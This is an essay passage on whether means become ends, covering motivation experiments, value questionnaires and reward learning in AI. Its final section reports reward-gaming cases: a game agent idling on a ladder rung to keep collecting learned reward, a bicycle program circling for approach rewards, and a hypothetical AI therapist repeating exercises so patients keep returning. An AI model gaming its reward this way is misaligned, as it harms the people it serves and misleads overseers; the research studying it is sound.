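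Earlier theories tended to treat certain goals, such as curiosity or mastery, as the intrinsic ones. Kruglanski and his colleagues think a goal's content doesn't determine whether it is intrinsic. Fishbach and Woolley give the example of a traveller who gets vaccinated before visiting a foreign country. She has the injection because she is curious about the country, but she doesn't have the injection for its own sake. Conversely, a gambler can find trying to win money thrilling, even though money is the standard example of an external reward.

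The theory lists four causes of fusion:

- **Repeated pairing.** If a woman often feels that she is expressing herself when she does a certain task at work, she comes to associate the two.
- **A unique link.** An author who can express herself only by writing, and who writes for no other reason, will have a very strong link between writing and self-expression.
- **Similarity.** A training course fits the goal of improving at one's job much better than it fits the goal of relaxing, even if the brochure promises relaxation.
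- **Immediacy.** Someone who solves a riddle gets the satisfaction at once, while someone who studies for a degree may wait two years.

Once the activity and the goal are fused, the person sees the activity as a very effective way to reach the goal, so she does more of it. She also begins to feel during the activity what she would feel on reaching the goal. That feeling may be relief rather than pleasure in the ordinary sense, for example if her goal is to get through an inspection without criticism.

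Both pairing and immediacy suggest that rewards can increase intrinsic motivation, so the theory differs from the view that rewards simply crowd it out.

### A bonus now or in a month

Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach's *It's about time* (2018) reports five experiments on the timing of rewards. Most earlier researchers had compared a reward with no reward, but Woolley and Fishbach compared early rewards with late ones. In their main comparison, everyone was therefore working for a reward, and only the delay differed.

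One experiment compared two ways of thinking about a late-night news programme, with no money involved in the comparison. Some people thought about what they gained while watching, such as learning something new. Others thought about what they would gain later, such as having something to talk about. The first group was more intrinsically motivated to watch the programme.

In another experiment, people looked for differences between two pictures and expected a bonus either straight afterwards or in a month. Kelley (2018), in a Cornell University news release also called *It's about time*, reports that the immediate bonus raised the share who continued after the reward ended by almost 20%. In a reading experiment, an immediate bonus raised the number who read on by 35% compared with a delayed one, while a larger bonus raised it by 19% compared with a smaller one. These figures are hard to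 interpret because the release gives no starting levels. If half of the people with a late bonus continued, an increase of 20% could mean that 60% or 70% of those with an immediate bonus did.

The reading experiment partly supports the toy model. In the model, a larger bonus lends more strength to the reading, so people should value the reading more afterwards, and apparently they did. But the model doesn't account for the bonus's delay, which seems to have mattered more than its size.

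In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the reading experiment at a Chinese university. Their 87 students read an extract from a translation of *Meditations* and rated their interest and enjoyment from 1 to 7, as well as their willingness to go on reading. All of them received a basic payment. The average score was 5.15 for students who expected an extra 5 yuan immediately, 4.41 for those who expected it in three days and 3.77 for those who expected no extra money.

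The students gave these ratings before the extra money arrived, so they may have mistaken cheerfulness about the cash for enjoyment of Marcus Aurelius. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 58 students, who came back three days later to read another extract. The early group had already had its money and expected nothing more, while the late group was about to be paid. If cheerfulness about money explained the ratings, the late group should now have scored higher, but it scored 4.41 and the early group scored 5.18.

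The reversal is clever, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference is about half a standard deviation, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 1.53 points, barely excludes zero. By then the late group had also read two extracts without receiving any of its extra money, and may have been annoyed. A third experiment varied the size and timing of the reward separately, and again found that timing mattered independently of size.

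None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether anyone had acquired a new interest, such as one in Stoic philosophy. They measured only short-term results, such as a few more pages or answers to a questionnaire after three days.

### The drawing experiment again

Fusion theory explains the drawing result through the second of its four causes, the unique link. In Fishbach and Woolley's account, the children drew to express themselves. The certificate gave drawing a second goal, which weakened its link to self-expression. Once the certificates stopped, only that weakened link remained.

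For illustration, suppose that drawing has a total link strength of 1 to divide among its goals. At first, all of it goes to self-expression. Once drawing also serves to win certificates, each goal gets 0.5. Take the certificates away and the child is left with 0.5, half of what she had. (The children promised a certificate did draw about half as much as those who got nothing, but the numbers here were chosen for simplicity, so nothing hangs on that.)

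Other experiments fit this idea. Children aged three to five ate fewer carrots or crackers after hearing that the food would help them learn to read or count. In another experiment, children enjoyed a booklet that combined reading with colouring. When the experimenters took either activity away, the children lost interest in the one that remained. Each activity could undermine interest in the other without any payment, which is hard to explain if the harm comes from money or from a feeling of being controlled.

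However, the children who drew for a certificate received it as soon as they had finished. The certificate should have made them like drawing more according to the theory's rule about immediacy, but less according to its rule about unique links. The theory has no weights for deciding between the two rules, so it could have fit either result.

Fishbach and Woolley answer that people interpret rewards differently in different settings. Adults expect payment for work, so a bonus doesn't change what the work is for. Small children don't expect payment for drawing, so they wonder what a payment means. This seems right and agrees with an experiment in which a small payment reduced people's interest in a task described as a favour but not in the same task described as additional work. But the theory needs to add people's expectations to its four causes, as a fifth or at least as a condition on the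 others.

### Does fusion still need an end?

Each of the four causes connects an activity to a goal the person already has. If she didn't care about expressing herself, it wouldn't matter how often she did so by writing. The feelings that spread to the activity must also have a source. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* defines intrinsic motivation as experiencing a pursuit as an end in itself, with benefits that can't be separated from it. Those benefits must matter to the person for some reason.

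If self-expression matters to the author because it has fused with an even earlier goal, we still have to explain why that earlier goal matters. The chain of goals has to start with something that fusion didn't produce, just as Ngo's account has to start with early values.

The word "fusion" also seems to cover two different things. Fishbach and Woolley point out that it would be odd to ask someone why she is taking a stroll in the park, since she is strolling in order to stroll. She has no separate goal to fuse with the activity, and wanting to stroll in this way is what people have always meant by wanting something for its own sake. The gambler, by contrast, has a goal beyond pulling the lever. He and the stroller may both feel absorbed, but if he walks away when we tell him the machine will never pay out again, he was pulling the lever as a means, even if it felt like an end.

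This is also a problem for one of Fishbach and Woolley's animal examples. A pigeon that pecks for food becomes visibly excited while pecking, and they suggest it "seems to value pecking as an end in itself". But pigeons usually stop pecking when the food stops coming. The pecking gains learned value, like the light that comes on before a rat is fed, and loses it in the same way.

The first consequence of fusion is that the more an activity has fused with its goal, the more effective the person believes it to be at reaching that goal. By the belief test, though, an activity wanted because it is effective is a means. So the theory puts people who want an activity for no further reason at the top of the continuum, together with people who are completely convinced that it works.

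A supporter could reply that the feelings outlast the belief, and the people who kept reading after the bonus ended are some evidence for this. An obvious next experiment would bring them back for ten more sessions without a bonus to see whether the extra interest fades, as learned value would.

### Learning to like effort

Effort is a hard test of the idea that a means can become an end, because people generally dislike it. Kukkonen and colleagues (2025) describe the finding that mental effort feels unpleasant as robust, and note that people prefer to avoid it. If people can learn to value even effort for itself, the practice prediction is much better supported.

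The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed, in a theory he called learned industriousness, that effort itself becomes rewarding when hard work regularly brings larger rewards, because the feeling of effort comes to signal a reward. *The pleasure of effort* describes early support from rats and children, who worked harder and persisted longer on a task if they had earlier been rewarded for doing something hard rather than something easy.

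Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, looked for the same thing in adults. Their 121 laboratory participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty while instruments recorded their hearts' responses as a measure of effort. The researchers paid one group for effort rather than for correct answers. In the comparison group, payment didn't depend on effort. Everyone then chose how difficult a set of mathematics problems they would do, knowing they could earn no more money.

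People who had been paid for effort on memory tests went on to choose harder arithmetic problems. Online experiments with 1,457 more people gave similar results overall. The change of task is a great strength of the design, because an hour of memory tests can't give people a habit of choosing hard arithmetic, whereas someone who keeps pressing the same lever may be doing so out of habit.

Hause Lin, Andrew Westbrook, Frank Fan and Michael Inzlicht drew more cautious conclusions in *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024). They separated payment for choosing a hard task from payment for doing well at it. They found limited evidence that people paid for effort kept choosing harder versions of the same task after the pay stopped, and mixed evidence that this carried over to an unrelated task. Clay and her colleagues had reported that carryover, so it may depend on details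 of the procedure that nobody has yet identified.

It is also unclear whether the people who chose hard problems wanted effort for its own sake. *Training Willpower* explains Eisenberger's theory that the feeling of effort raises a person's expectation of a large reward, which makes effort valuable as a sign of that reward. The participants knew there was no money to come, but years of school reports may have left them with a vague sense that trying hard is rewarded. They may also have gathered that these experimenters approved of effort.

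*Breaking Procrastination Down*, a new study, gives some reason to take the lifetime of experience seriously. Feedback after each small step of a task made people's effort feel more rewarding, though they reported no more effort than other participants. The researchers doubted that anyone had learned a new value in one session. They thought the feedback had revived associations between effort and reward that people already had. An hour of paid memory tests may work the same way.

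If people do learn to value effort, this could help explain why some of CareerBuilder's respondents wanted to keep working but not in their current job. A job that reliably rewards hard work might teach someone to like hard work in general without making her like the job. This would be a kind of crystallisation, but of a more general goal than the one she had practised.

### Pupils who wrote about usefulness

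Teachers who want pupils to like science often tell them how useful it is. Fusion theory and the carrot result give them some reason to worry. In a study published in 2009, Chris Hulleman and Judith Harackiewicz tried something slightly different. They had 262 high-school pupils write short essays during a term, randomly assigning some to relate what they were learning to their own lives and others to summarise it.

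Among pupils who had expected to do badly, those who wrote about their lives ended the term more interested in science than those who wrote summaries, and their grades were nearly two-thirds of a letter grade higher. Writing about their lives had no clear benefit for pupils who had expected to do well.

Hulleman and other colleagues repeated the study in 2017 with college students taking psychology and again found that weaker students benefited. The effect was largest among low-performing men, who scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on the final exam. That subgroup result calls for some care, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one that did well.

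Who points out the usefulness seems to matter. In 2015, Elizabeth Canning and Harackiewicz taught people a new method of mental arithmetic. Telling them it was useful reduced interest among those who lacked confidence, whereas inviting them to think of their own uses for it increased that group's interest. This would explain why usefulness helped the science pupils but put the younger children off carrots. It also fits Deci and Ryan's view that people adopt a reason more readily when they don't feel pressured to accept it.

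These pupils are a promising case for the single-kind model, because they became interested in an activity after finding another purpose for it. But they may be interested in science only because they now think it useful. A boy who wants to be a mechanic and realises that physics explains engines may follow the lessons closely until he decides to be a chef. To test this, researchers would have to find pupils whose plans had changed and ask whether they still read about physics, since exam results and an end-of-term questionnaire would not show the difference.

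### When payment builds liking

Payment is most likely to reduce liking when people already enjoy the activity, know about the reward beforehand and don't normally expect one for that sort of thing. It is most likely to increase liking when the task is dull or already a job, when the reward comes quickly, and possibly when it depends on effort. Praise usually increases liking.

The effect of a second motive also seems to depend on how closely it is connected to the activity. Cadets at West Point, the American military academy, who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate and become officers than those who wanted only to develop themselves. Paid firefighters, however, signed up for the most overtime if they both enjoyed the work and wanted to help people. Fishbach and Woolley's explanation is that the cadets had too many reasons and the firefighters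 had too few without the second, but this would have been hard to predict. A better explanation may be that helping people is part of a firefighter's work, while getting a good civilian job is not part of a soldier's. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019), in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, criticise the long tradition of treating the relation between means and ends as arbitrary, and these two cases suggest that their criticism is justified.

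We could try to build some of this into the toy model by letting payment pull a goal's own strength towards a middling level, say 5. Each year, the goal moves a tenth of the way there:

own strength next year = own strength this year + 0.1 × (5 − own strength this year)

A clerk who starts with a strength of 1 for filing would reach 1.4 after a year and about 3.6 after ten. A violinist who starts at 8 and turns professional would fall to 7.7 after a year and about 6.0 after ten. The rule gets the direction of change right for both dull and well-loved activities, but it also implies that the clerk and the violinist will eventually feel the same about their work, which is hard to believe. It would still fail for the drawing experiment, where the change took six minutes rather than the years the rule predicts.

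The practice prediction therefore has to account for why people practise, when the reward arrives and whether they liked the activity to begin with, as well as a growth rate. Initial liking also affects who practises. Woolley and Fishbach found that people who got more enjoyment from pursuing their New Year's resolutions were more likely to still be pursuing them two months later, but those who thought their resolutions more important were not. So people who have pursued something for twenty years, like long-serving employees, may simply be the ones who enjoyed it early on.

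Fusion theory doesn't support the continuum prediction either, although it puts activities on a scale. The scale measures how far an activity has fused with its goal, and Fishbach and Woolley say that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation are independent of each other. One point on a line between means and end can't describe someone with plenty of both kinds of motivation, so the theory needs two numbers for each activity, as the toy model did.

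A more direct test of the continuum prediction would be to remove the reward or other purpose from many activities and record how much people still do each one after several months. If they drop nearly all of some activities and keep nearly all of others, the activities would form the two clusters that plex suspected.

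## Questionnaires that sort values into terminal and instrumental

Asking people what they value is faster and much cheaper than removing the purpose from one activity after another. In 1973 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey that divides values into "terminal" and "instrumental". Later psychologists found that they could describe people's values well without this division. Their finding may support the single-kind model less than it seems to, because Rokeach used the two words in an unusual sense.

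### Two lists of eighteen

Rokeach defined a value as a lasting belief that some way of behaving, or some "end-state of existence", is better than its opposite. *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues, 2022) reprints his two lists of values. The 18 terminal values are end states, such as freedom, happiness, wisdom, salvation, a comfortable life and a world at peace. The 18 instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being ambitious, clean, polite, courageous, obedient and honest.

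People rank the values in each list by how important they are as guiding principles in their lives. Because they rank the two lists separately, the results can't show whether someone cares more about freedom or about honesty.

The same division appears in a thesis by Charles Hollen, who tried out two ranking scales on psychology students at Michigan State University in 1966. He described terminal values as "end-states worth attaining" and instrumental values as "how one ought to behave".

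Rokeach thought that good conduct helps to bring about good end states, although he didn't match each instrumental value to a particular terminal one. But he didn't ask people why they valued the things they ranked. A shopkeeper may rank honesty first because customers come back to a shop they trust. Her neighbour, who also ranks it first, would return a wallet that nobody had seen her find. Rokeach's survey classifies honesty as an instrumental value for both women, although in the usual sense of the words it is instrumental for the shopkeeper and terminal for her neighbour.

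| | Wanted for its own sake | Wanted as a means |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Pleasure, for someone who just enjoys it | National security, for someone who wants her family to be safe |
| Way of behaving | Honesty, for the neighbour | Honesty, for the shopkeeper |

Rokeach's lists separate the rows of this table, while the usual distinction separates the columns.

Whether a value seems terminal or instrumental depends partly on grammar. Rokeach wrote his instrumental values as adjectives, such as "honest" and "obedient". De Wet and colleagues print them as nouns, which makes "honesty" look as much like a goal as the terminal value "wisdom".

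Gibbins and Walker, in *Multiple interpretations of the Rokeach value survey*, argued that the survey measures each value badly. They asked 71 people which of several interpretations of each terminal value they had in mind when they filled in the survey, and the answers varied. If one person takes "freedom" to mean free elections and another to mean having no boss, their rankings don't show what they want, let alone why they want it.

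Some evidence also supported Rokeach. Posner and Munson (1980), in *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey*, had students, parents, businessmen and members of the public rate the values instead of ranking them. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found two distinct categories of value.

### Putting values on a map

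The psychologist Shalom Schwartz at first agreed with Rokeach. In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, Schwartz and Bilsky (1987) analysed how 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany rated Rokeach's 36 values. They used smallest space analysis, which maps each value as a point and places two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. An exciting life and a varied life would be close together, for example, while an exciting life and detachment from worldly concerns would be far apart.

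The terminal and instrumental values fell in separate regions on both maps. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) reported the same division in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States.

For *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz changed the survey to a questionnaire with two lists of values, the first with 30 nouns and the second with 26 adjectives. People rated each value from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating the rest of each list, they had to read through it and rate their most and least important values, so that they would use the scale in a similar way on both lists.

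*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) extended Schwartz's work from 20 countries to 44, with 97 samples and 25,863 people. Most of the samples were of schoolteachers or university students. Schwartz no longer found any sign of separate regions for terminal and instrumental values. He also noted that earlier factor analyses of Rokeach's two lists combined, including Rokeach's own, had given the distinction little support.

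He thought the earlier maps had probably separated the two kinds because people used the rating scale differently on each list. Suppose each person rates a little too generously or too harshly on each list, independently of the other. If this bias has half the variance of people's real opinions about any one value, two values with unrelated meanings will have a correlation of 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 0.33, when they are on the same list, and 0 when they are on different lists. The map would then show two regions even if nobody had thought about means and ends. The same effect might explain Posner and Munson's two categories, if they also presented the lists one after the other.

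Schwartz also cites a study by Weishut (1989), in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, including 16 that appeared in both forms, like "honest" and "honesty". The wording made almost no difference to how important the teachers considered a value, where it fell on the map or what else it correlated with. This is good evidence against Rokeach's division because it doesn't depend on Schwartz's correction for how people used the scale.

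### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz organised values by what they aim at. He argued that everyone has to meet biological needs, deal with other people and help their group survive, and he derived ten types of value from these requirements. He arranged them around a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Tradition sits just outside conformity rather than beside it, because both involve giving way to what others expect.

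Neighboring values on the circle are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone trying to get ahead at work often has less time for people who need her help, so achievement lies opposite benevolence. Stimulation lies opposite tradition for a similar reason.

The contrast between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the contrast between self-interest and concern for others appeared in 94. The finer divisions were less reliable. All ten types formed separate regions in only 29% of samples, though types that overlapped were usually neighbours on the circle. The results also led Schwartz to drop a proposed eleventh type, spirituality, because it formed its own region in only 42% of samples.

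The circle also helps to predict attitudes. Schwartz describes a study of 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel who said how willing they were to have social contact with Israeli Arabs. Willingness correlated with universalism at 0.40. Moving around the circle, the correlation fell to 0.32 for self-direction, 0.05 for power and −0.41 for tradition, then rose to 0.13 for benevolence. Seven of the value types together explained 39% of the variation in the teachers' willingness.

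Researchers seem to have lost little by dropping Rokeach's division of values into terminal and instrumental. De Wet and colleagues gave 453 students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa a version of Rokeach's survey and a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Six of Rokeach's values did not fit the structure of the short questionnaire, but all six are in Schwartz's longer one.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided the circle into 19 values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. They separated safety for oneself from order in society, for instance, because research in Italy, Spain and Germany had found that only concern about order predicted a negative view of immigration. They also stressed that values form a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, so the number of divisions is partly a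 matter of convenience.

### Why the map can't settle the question

A supporter of the single-kind model could point out that Schwartz's theory, the most successful theory of values in psychology, treats all values as goals, arranges them on a continuum and puts none at the top. Schwartz also suggested that researchers stop using the terminal–instrumental distinction. However, his results count against Rokeach's version of the distinction much more than against the usual one.

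His continuum runs between goals with different content, such as pleasure and excitement, and doesn't measure how much a person wants each goal as a means. A politician may want power only so that she can build hospitals, and later come to love power for itself. If she considers power equally important throughout, her survey answers will stay the same, even though this is the kind of change the continuum prediction is about.

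The map might not show separate regions even if everyone distinguished sharply between means and ends. Suppose three people value pleasure at 2, 4 and 6. They care about wealth only because it can bring them pleasure, and each thinks being rich would raise their chance of pleasure by 0.5. Wealth is then worth 1, 2 and 3 to them. The two sets of ratings are perfectly correlated, so wealth would be right next to pleasure on the map. A means should tend to be close to its own end, rather than in a separate region with the other means.

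Schwartz's survey also leaves out the most obvious means, such as having one's car keys in one's pocket, because he defines values as goals that apply across situations. Without such items, the survey can't be used to test whether there is a gap between wanting the keys as a means and wanting the chocolate for its own sake. Wealth is on the list, but many people could easily want most of the other values for their own sake.

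An importance rating combines what a thing is worth in itself with what it is worth as a means, as the runner's 0.5 did, so we can't tell from the rating how much comes from each. Schwartz argues that someone who ranks "helpful" as important must see helpfulness as an important end state, but she may only have noticed that helpful people get promoted.

Later questionnaires have the same limitation. In one of Schwartz's, people read short descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be creative, and say how similar they are to that person. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a new version for the European Social Survey, in which every item begins "It is important to this person". An advertising copywriter who needs new ideas to keep her job and a painter who never shows anyone her pictures could give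 identical answers.

### Asking why

To test the distinction in its usual sense, a questionnaire would need questions that separate means from ends. People could first rate a value as they do now and list anything they hope it will lead to. They would then rate it again, assuming it led to none of those things. They could also rate how important it would be if they already had everything on the list. The Dutch questionnaire about work has one item like this, about carrying on without pay.

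Suppose a woman rates both wealth and honesty at 6. She would rate wealth at 0 if money no longer bought anything, and honesty at 5 if being honest never made anyone trust her. Researchers could collect such answers for a hundred goals, from car keys to world peace, and see whether the drops in rating form two clusters or spread out evenly.

The answers may be unreliable. People may claim to value honesty for itself because that sounds better. They may not know why they value something, particularly if they have valued it since childhood. Some questions are also hard to make sense of, such as those that ask people to imagine a world at peace in which nobody is any safer.

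Researchers could compare the answers with how people rate a value after they actually lose the end it served. They might ask employees near retirement to rate the importance of ambition and explain why they value it, then ask them to rate it again two years after they stop work. Those who valued ambition only as a way to get promoted should then rate it much lower.

A fall in the ratings wouldn't be enough by itself, though. Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that people generally come to care less about values they can no longer pursue and more about those they can easily attain. (Power and security are exceptions, because people tend to value them more when they are hard to get.) So someone who valued ambition for its own sake might also rate it lower after retiring. It would be more useful to compare people who gave different reasons beforehand but lost the same opportunities. If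 ambition falls just as far among those who said they valued it for itself, their answers about why they valued it were probably not very informative.

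## A machine that infers a person's goals from choices

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people why they value something. A computer program that infers what someone wants from her choices has only those choices to learn from, and they can look the same whether she wants something for itself or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who has an AI assistant and picks vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

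Marklund and his colleagues found a simple case in which a small error in telling Alice's means from her ends leads to the worst possible result. This is surprising because an assistant that treated her means as ends would still steer her towards things she considers useful.

### Queueing forever

Their example has three abstract states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. A music fan waiting for her favourite band to play nearby can illustrate them. An ordinary day at home (the common state) has a reward of 0, a day queueing in the rain for tickets (the instrumental goal) has a reward of −1, and a day at the concert (the terminal goal) has a large reward, M.

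The band rarely tours, so each day she has a small probability, ε, of getting from home to the queue. From the queue she can move on to the concert the next day or stay in the queue for as long as she likes. After the concert she goes home. The best plan is the one with the highest average reward per day.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/50. If she always moves on when she can, she waits 50 days on average, queues for one and hears the band on the next. Waiting brings 0, queuing −1 and hearing the band 100, so an average round of 52 days brings 99, or about 1.90 a day.

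Suppose an assistant plans her days using a reward function that is correct except that it scores the queue at +5, a twentieth of the concert's score.

| Plan | True reward per day | Distorted reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Queue for a day, then go to the concert | 99 ÷ 52 = 1.90 | 105 ÷ 52 = 2.02 |
| Queue forever | −1 | 5 |

The assistant would keep her in the rain forever, and no plan has a lower true reward. An error of three points is enough to cause this, even though the concert is worth 100. With these figures, any score for queueing above about 1.96 has the same effect.

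Marklund and colleagues are interested in errors that come from mixing reward with learned value, the estimate of reward still to come. They define the distorted reward as

distorted reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the degree of mixing, between 0 and 1. (Adding a constant or changing the scale makes no difference.) They measure value relative to the average reward. If we set the value of being at home to 0, the queue has a value of about 95.2 and the concert about 98.1. The queue's value is nearly as high as the concert's because the concert comes next. With only 5% mixing, the queue's score becomes 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 95.2 = 3.8, which is enough to trap her.

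They prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough. High-reward states must also be hard to revisit, and some low-reward state must be easy to revisit and lead to something valuable. If the fan could reach the queue every ten days on average, a score of 5 for queueing would do no harm, because going to the concert would earn 105 ÷ 12 = 8.75 a day. If the organisers sent everyone home after one day in the queue, she couldn't get stuck there.

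The theorem covers only the three-state example, but something similar has happened in a video game. In a 2018 study, a program trained on a learned reward function to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where it could collect the learned reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

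Marklund and his colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as hand washing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. If the AI's reward function rewarded each short success, the AI might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. The researchers accept that a well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but the AI might then get stuck on another intermediate step.

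### Why the fan seems to love queueing

The usual way to learn a reward function, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, is to show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips:

probability of choosing A = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1. The program then searches for the rewards that best fit the person's choices.

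But people also care about where a clip ends. If the fan compares a clip of herself going from home to the queue with one of herself staying at home, she will choose the first because the queue leads to the concert. The method doesn't represent anything after the end of the clip, so it can fit her choice only by giving queueing a high reward.

Marklund and his colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned reward can equal the value, apart from a constant. This happens when every comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states. The reward for the shared starting state cancels out, so only the values of the two end states can explain the choice. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value, but in the fan's case a small amount of value is enough.

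The remedy in Marklund and Van Roy (2024), *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, is to assume that people judge a clip by its rewards and by what they expect afterwards:

score of a clip = total reward in the clip + value of its last state

The program estimates the rewards and the values together. It can separate them because it counts rewards throughout the clip but value only at the end. Suppose the fan sees two clips that both end at the concert, one with one day of queueing and the other with four. The last state has the same value in both, so the comparison in effect holds the end fixed and varies the means. If she picks the shorter queue, the program can infer that she dislikes queueing.

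The values in this model are the person's own expectations, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought it could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so they put a high value on the other corners. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. With very short clips that ended in different places, the program needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from clips that ended in the same place.

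This is a strong result about what choices can reveal in principle, but the simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment doesn't show that real people choose this way. The model also treats each person's beliefs about how the world works as fixed, and doesn't allow for someone who becomes less sure of them while watching a clip. Marklund and his colleagues concede that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, which matters because an error of three points was enough to leave the fan in the rain.

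### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

Rewarding a means doesn't always do harm. Programmers often add rewards for progress because a program that gets a reward only at the very end may take a long time to learn anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. The programmer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

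bonus = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here g is the discount, as before.

For example, a walker wants to get from her house to a lake by way of a bridge. Reaching the lake gives her a reward of 10 and ends the walk. Let g be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at the bridge and 0 at the house and the lake. When she steps onto the bridge, she gains 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. When she leaves it in either direction, she loses 5, because 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5.

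If she goes straight to the lake, she gets 4.5 at the first step and 10 − 5 = 5 at the second. The total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as without the bonus. Each round trip between the house and the bridge gives her 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.

Now compare a flat bonus of 4.5 every time she arrives at the bridge, with nothing to pay when she leaves.

| Plan | No bonus | Bonus she pays back | Flat bonus |
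|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the lake | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Back and forth to the bridge forever | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |

With the flat bonus, she never gets to the lake. The bonus that she loses again when she leaves a state is harmless because, after discounting, the loss cancels the gain. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows that this bonus changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Other kinds of bonus can change the best policy in at least some environments.

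In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded the program for getting closer to the goal, it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each approach. Under the rule that Ng and his colleagues proposed, it would have lost that reward when it rode away. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball, which may collect more reward from touches than from scoring.

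The two bonuses also have different effects when the end loses its worth. Suppose the lake dries up and reaching it has a reward of 0. Under the bonus that she gives back, walking to the lake is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, so she has no more reason to go to the bridge than to stay at home. In the toy model's terms, the bridge had only borrowed strength. Under the flat bonus she still wants to go to the bridge, because it has strength of its own. The persistence prediction is that people can also keep wanting a means after its end has lost its worth.

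Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, the harmless kind of bonus affects learning in the same way as starting the agent with different value estimates. The bonus acts as a hint about where rewards lie, which experience gradually corrects if it is wrong. A novelist who feels pleased at finishing each chapter, and equally disappointed at having to throw one away, may therefore want only the finished book.

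### Why a planner might need new goals

The commenter who doubted Ngo's claim that new goals make planning easier pointed out that, for small problems, we can work out what to do directly from the goal, and asked why larger plans should be different.

Planners set subgoals partly because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ plans, or about 1.1 trillion. A planner that aims for a suitable landmark every five steps has to check only 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096. Since it can discard each landmark after passing it, this saving doesn't explain why a planner would start to value subgoals for their own sake.

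Limited foresight doesn't require this either. If the walker can look only one step ahead, she sees no reward near her house and has no reason to set out. If she gets the bonus at the bridge and loses it when she goes on to the lake, the step to the bridge is worth 4.5 and the step to the lake is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she reaches the lake. The bonus helps her find the best policy without changing it. This is a counterexample to Ngo's premise that nobody can create a goal without making it "terminal" in some sense, at least for planners in general, though the premise may still be true of people.

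The case for more independent goals comes from agents with other limitations. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it without going there. At each step the bird plans thoroughly from what it has learned. But its model of the world doesn't include where it has recently been, so the model predicts worms where the bird has found them before, even if it has just eaten there.

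The researchers judged the bird only by how many worms it ate in 10,000 steps. They then varied what the bird itself found rewarding.

| What the bird finds rewarding | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and, much more, doing what it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about worms ate very few because its plans, though well made, kept relying on a bad model. A harmless bonus, one that doesn't change which plan ranks best, wouldn't have helped, because the bird would still have preferred its mistaken plan. It needed a lasting reason to explore, regardless of what its model predicted.

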